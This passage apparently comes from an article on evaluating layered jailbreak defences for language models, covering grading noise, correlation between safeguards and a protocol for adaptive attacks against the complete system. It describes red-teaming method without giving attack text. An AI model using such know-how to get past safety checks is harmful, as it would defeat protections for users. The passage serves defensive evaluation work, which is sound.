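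Vicuna and Llama 2 are small models from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The grading was also noisy. A language model graded whether each attack had succeeded, and its verdicts differed on 4.7% of pairs when it graded the same response twice. One of the researchers labelled 618 responses, most of them difficult cases, and found 494 successful attacks where the automated graders had found 402. Errors of that size can't explain the difference between 74% and 3%, but they make small differences between the other safeguards unreliable.

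None of the seven safeguards was a self-assessment, so the study doesn't show how well several questions put to one model would work together. The refusal prompt and the perturbation vote are the closest to self-assessments, since both rely on the answering model's own tendency to refuse. Their same-behaviour phi was 0.53, no higher than for repeated attacks on the undefended model. Several self-assessments of the same request could be more strongly correlated.

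### The test a reviewer should demand

A reviewer should ask for both error rates for three kinds of system, using the same harmful goals and the same harmless requests:

1. **The undefended model.** This shows how many attacks would have failed anyway and how many harmless requests the model already refuses.
2. **Each member alone.** This shows whether a member does anything, and whether one of them does nearly all the work. A lower miss rate for one member doesn't guarantee a better stack. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, extra rules cut the rule set's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed.
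3. **The complete system, in the order and with the settings planned for release.** The attack should target this system directly, because neither error rate follows reliably from tests of the parts.

The team should use at least two attacks that work in different ways, run each with several random seeds, and report success rates by number of attempts. To choose between any-flag refusal and majority voting, the team should set both rules to the same false-refusal rate and have the attacker adapt to each one separately. Replaying prompts that beat one rule would make the other look safer than it is.
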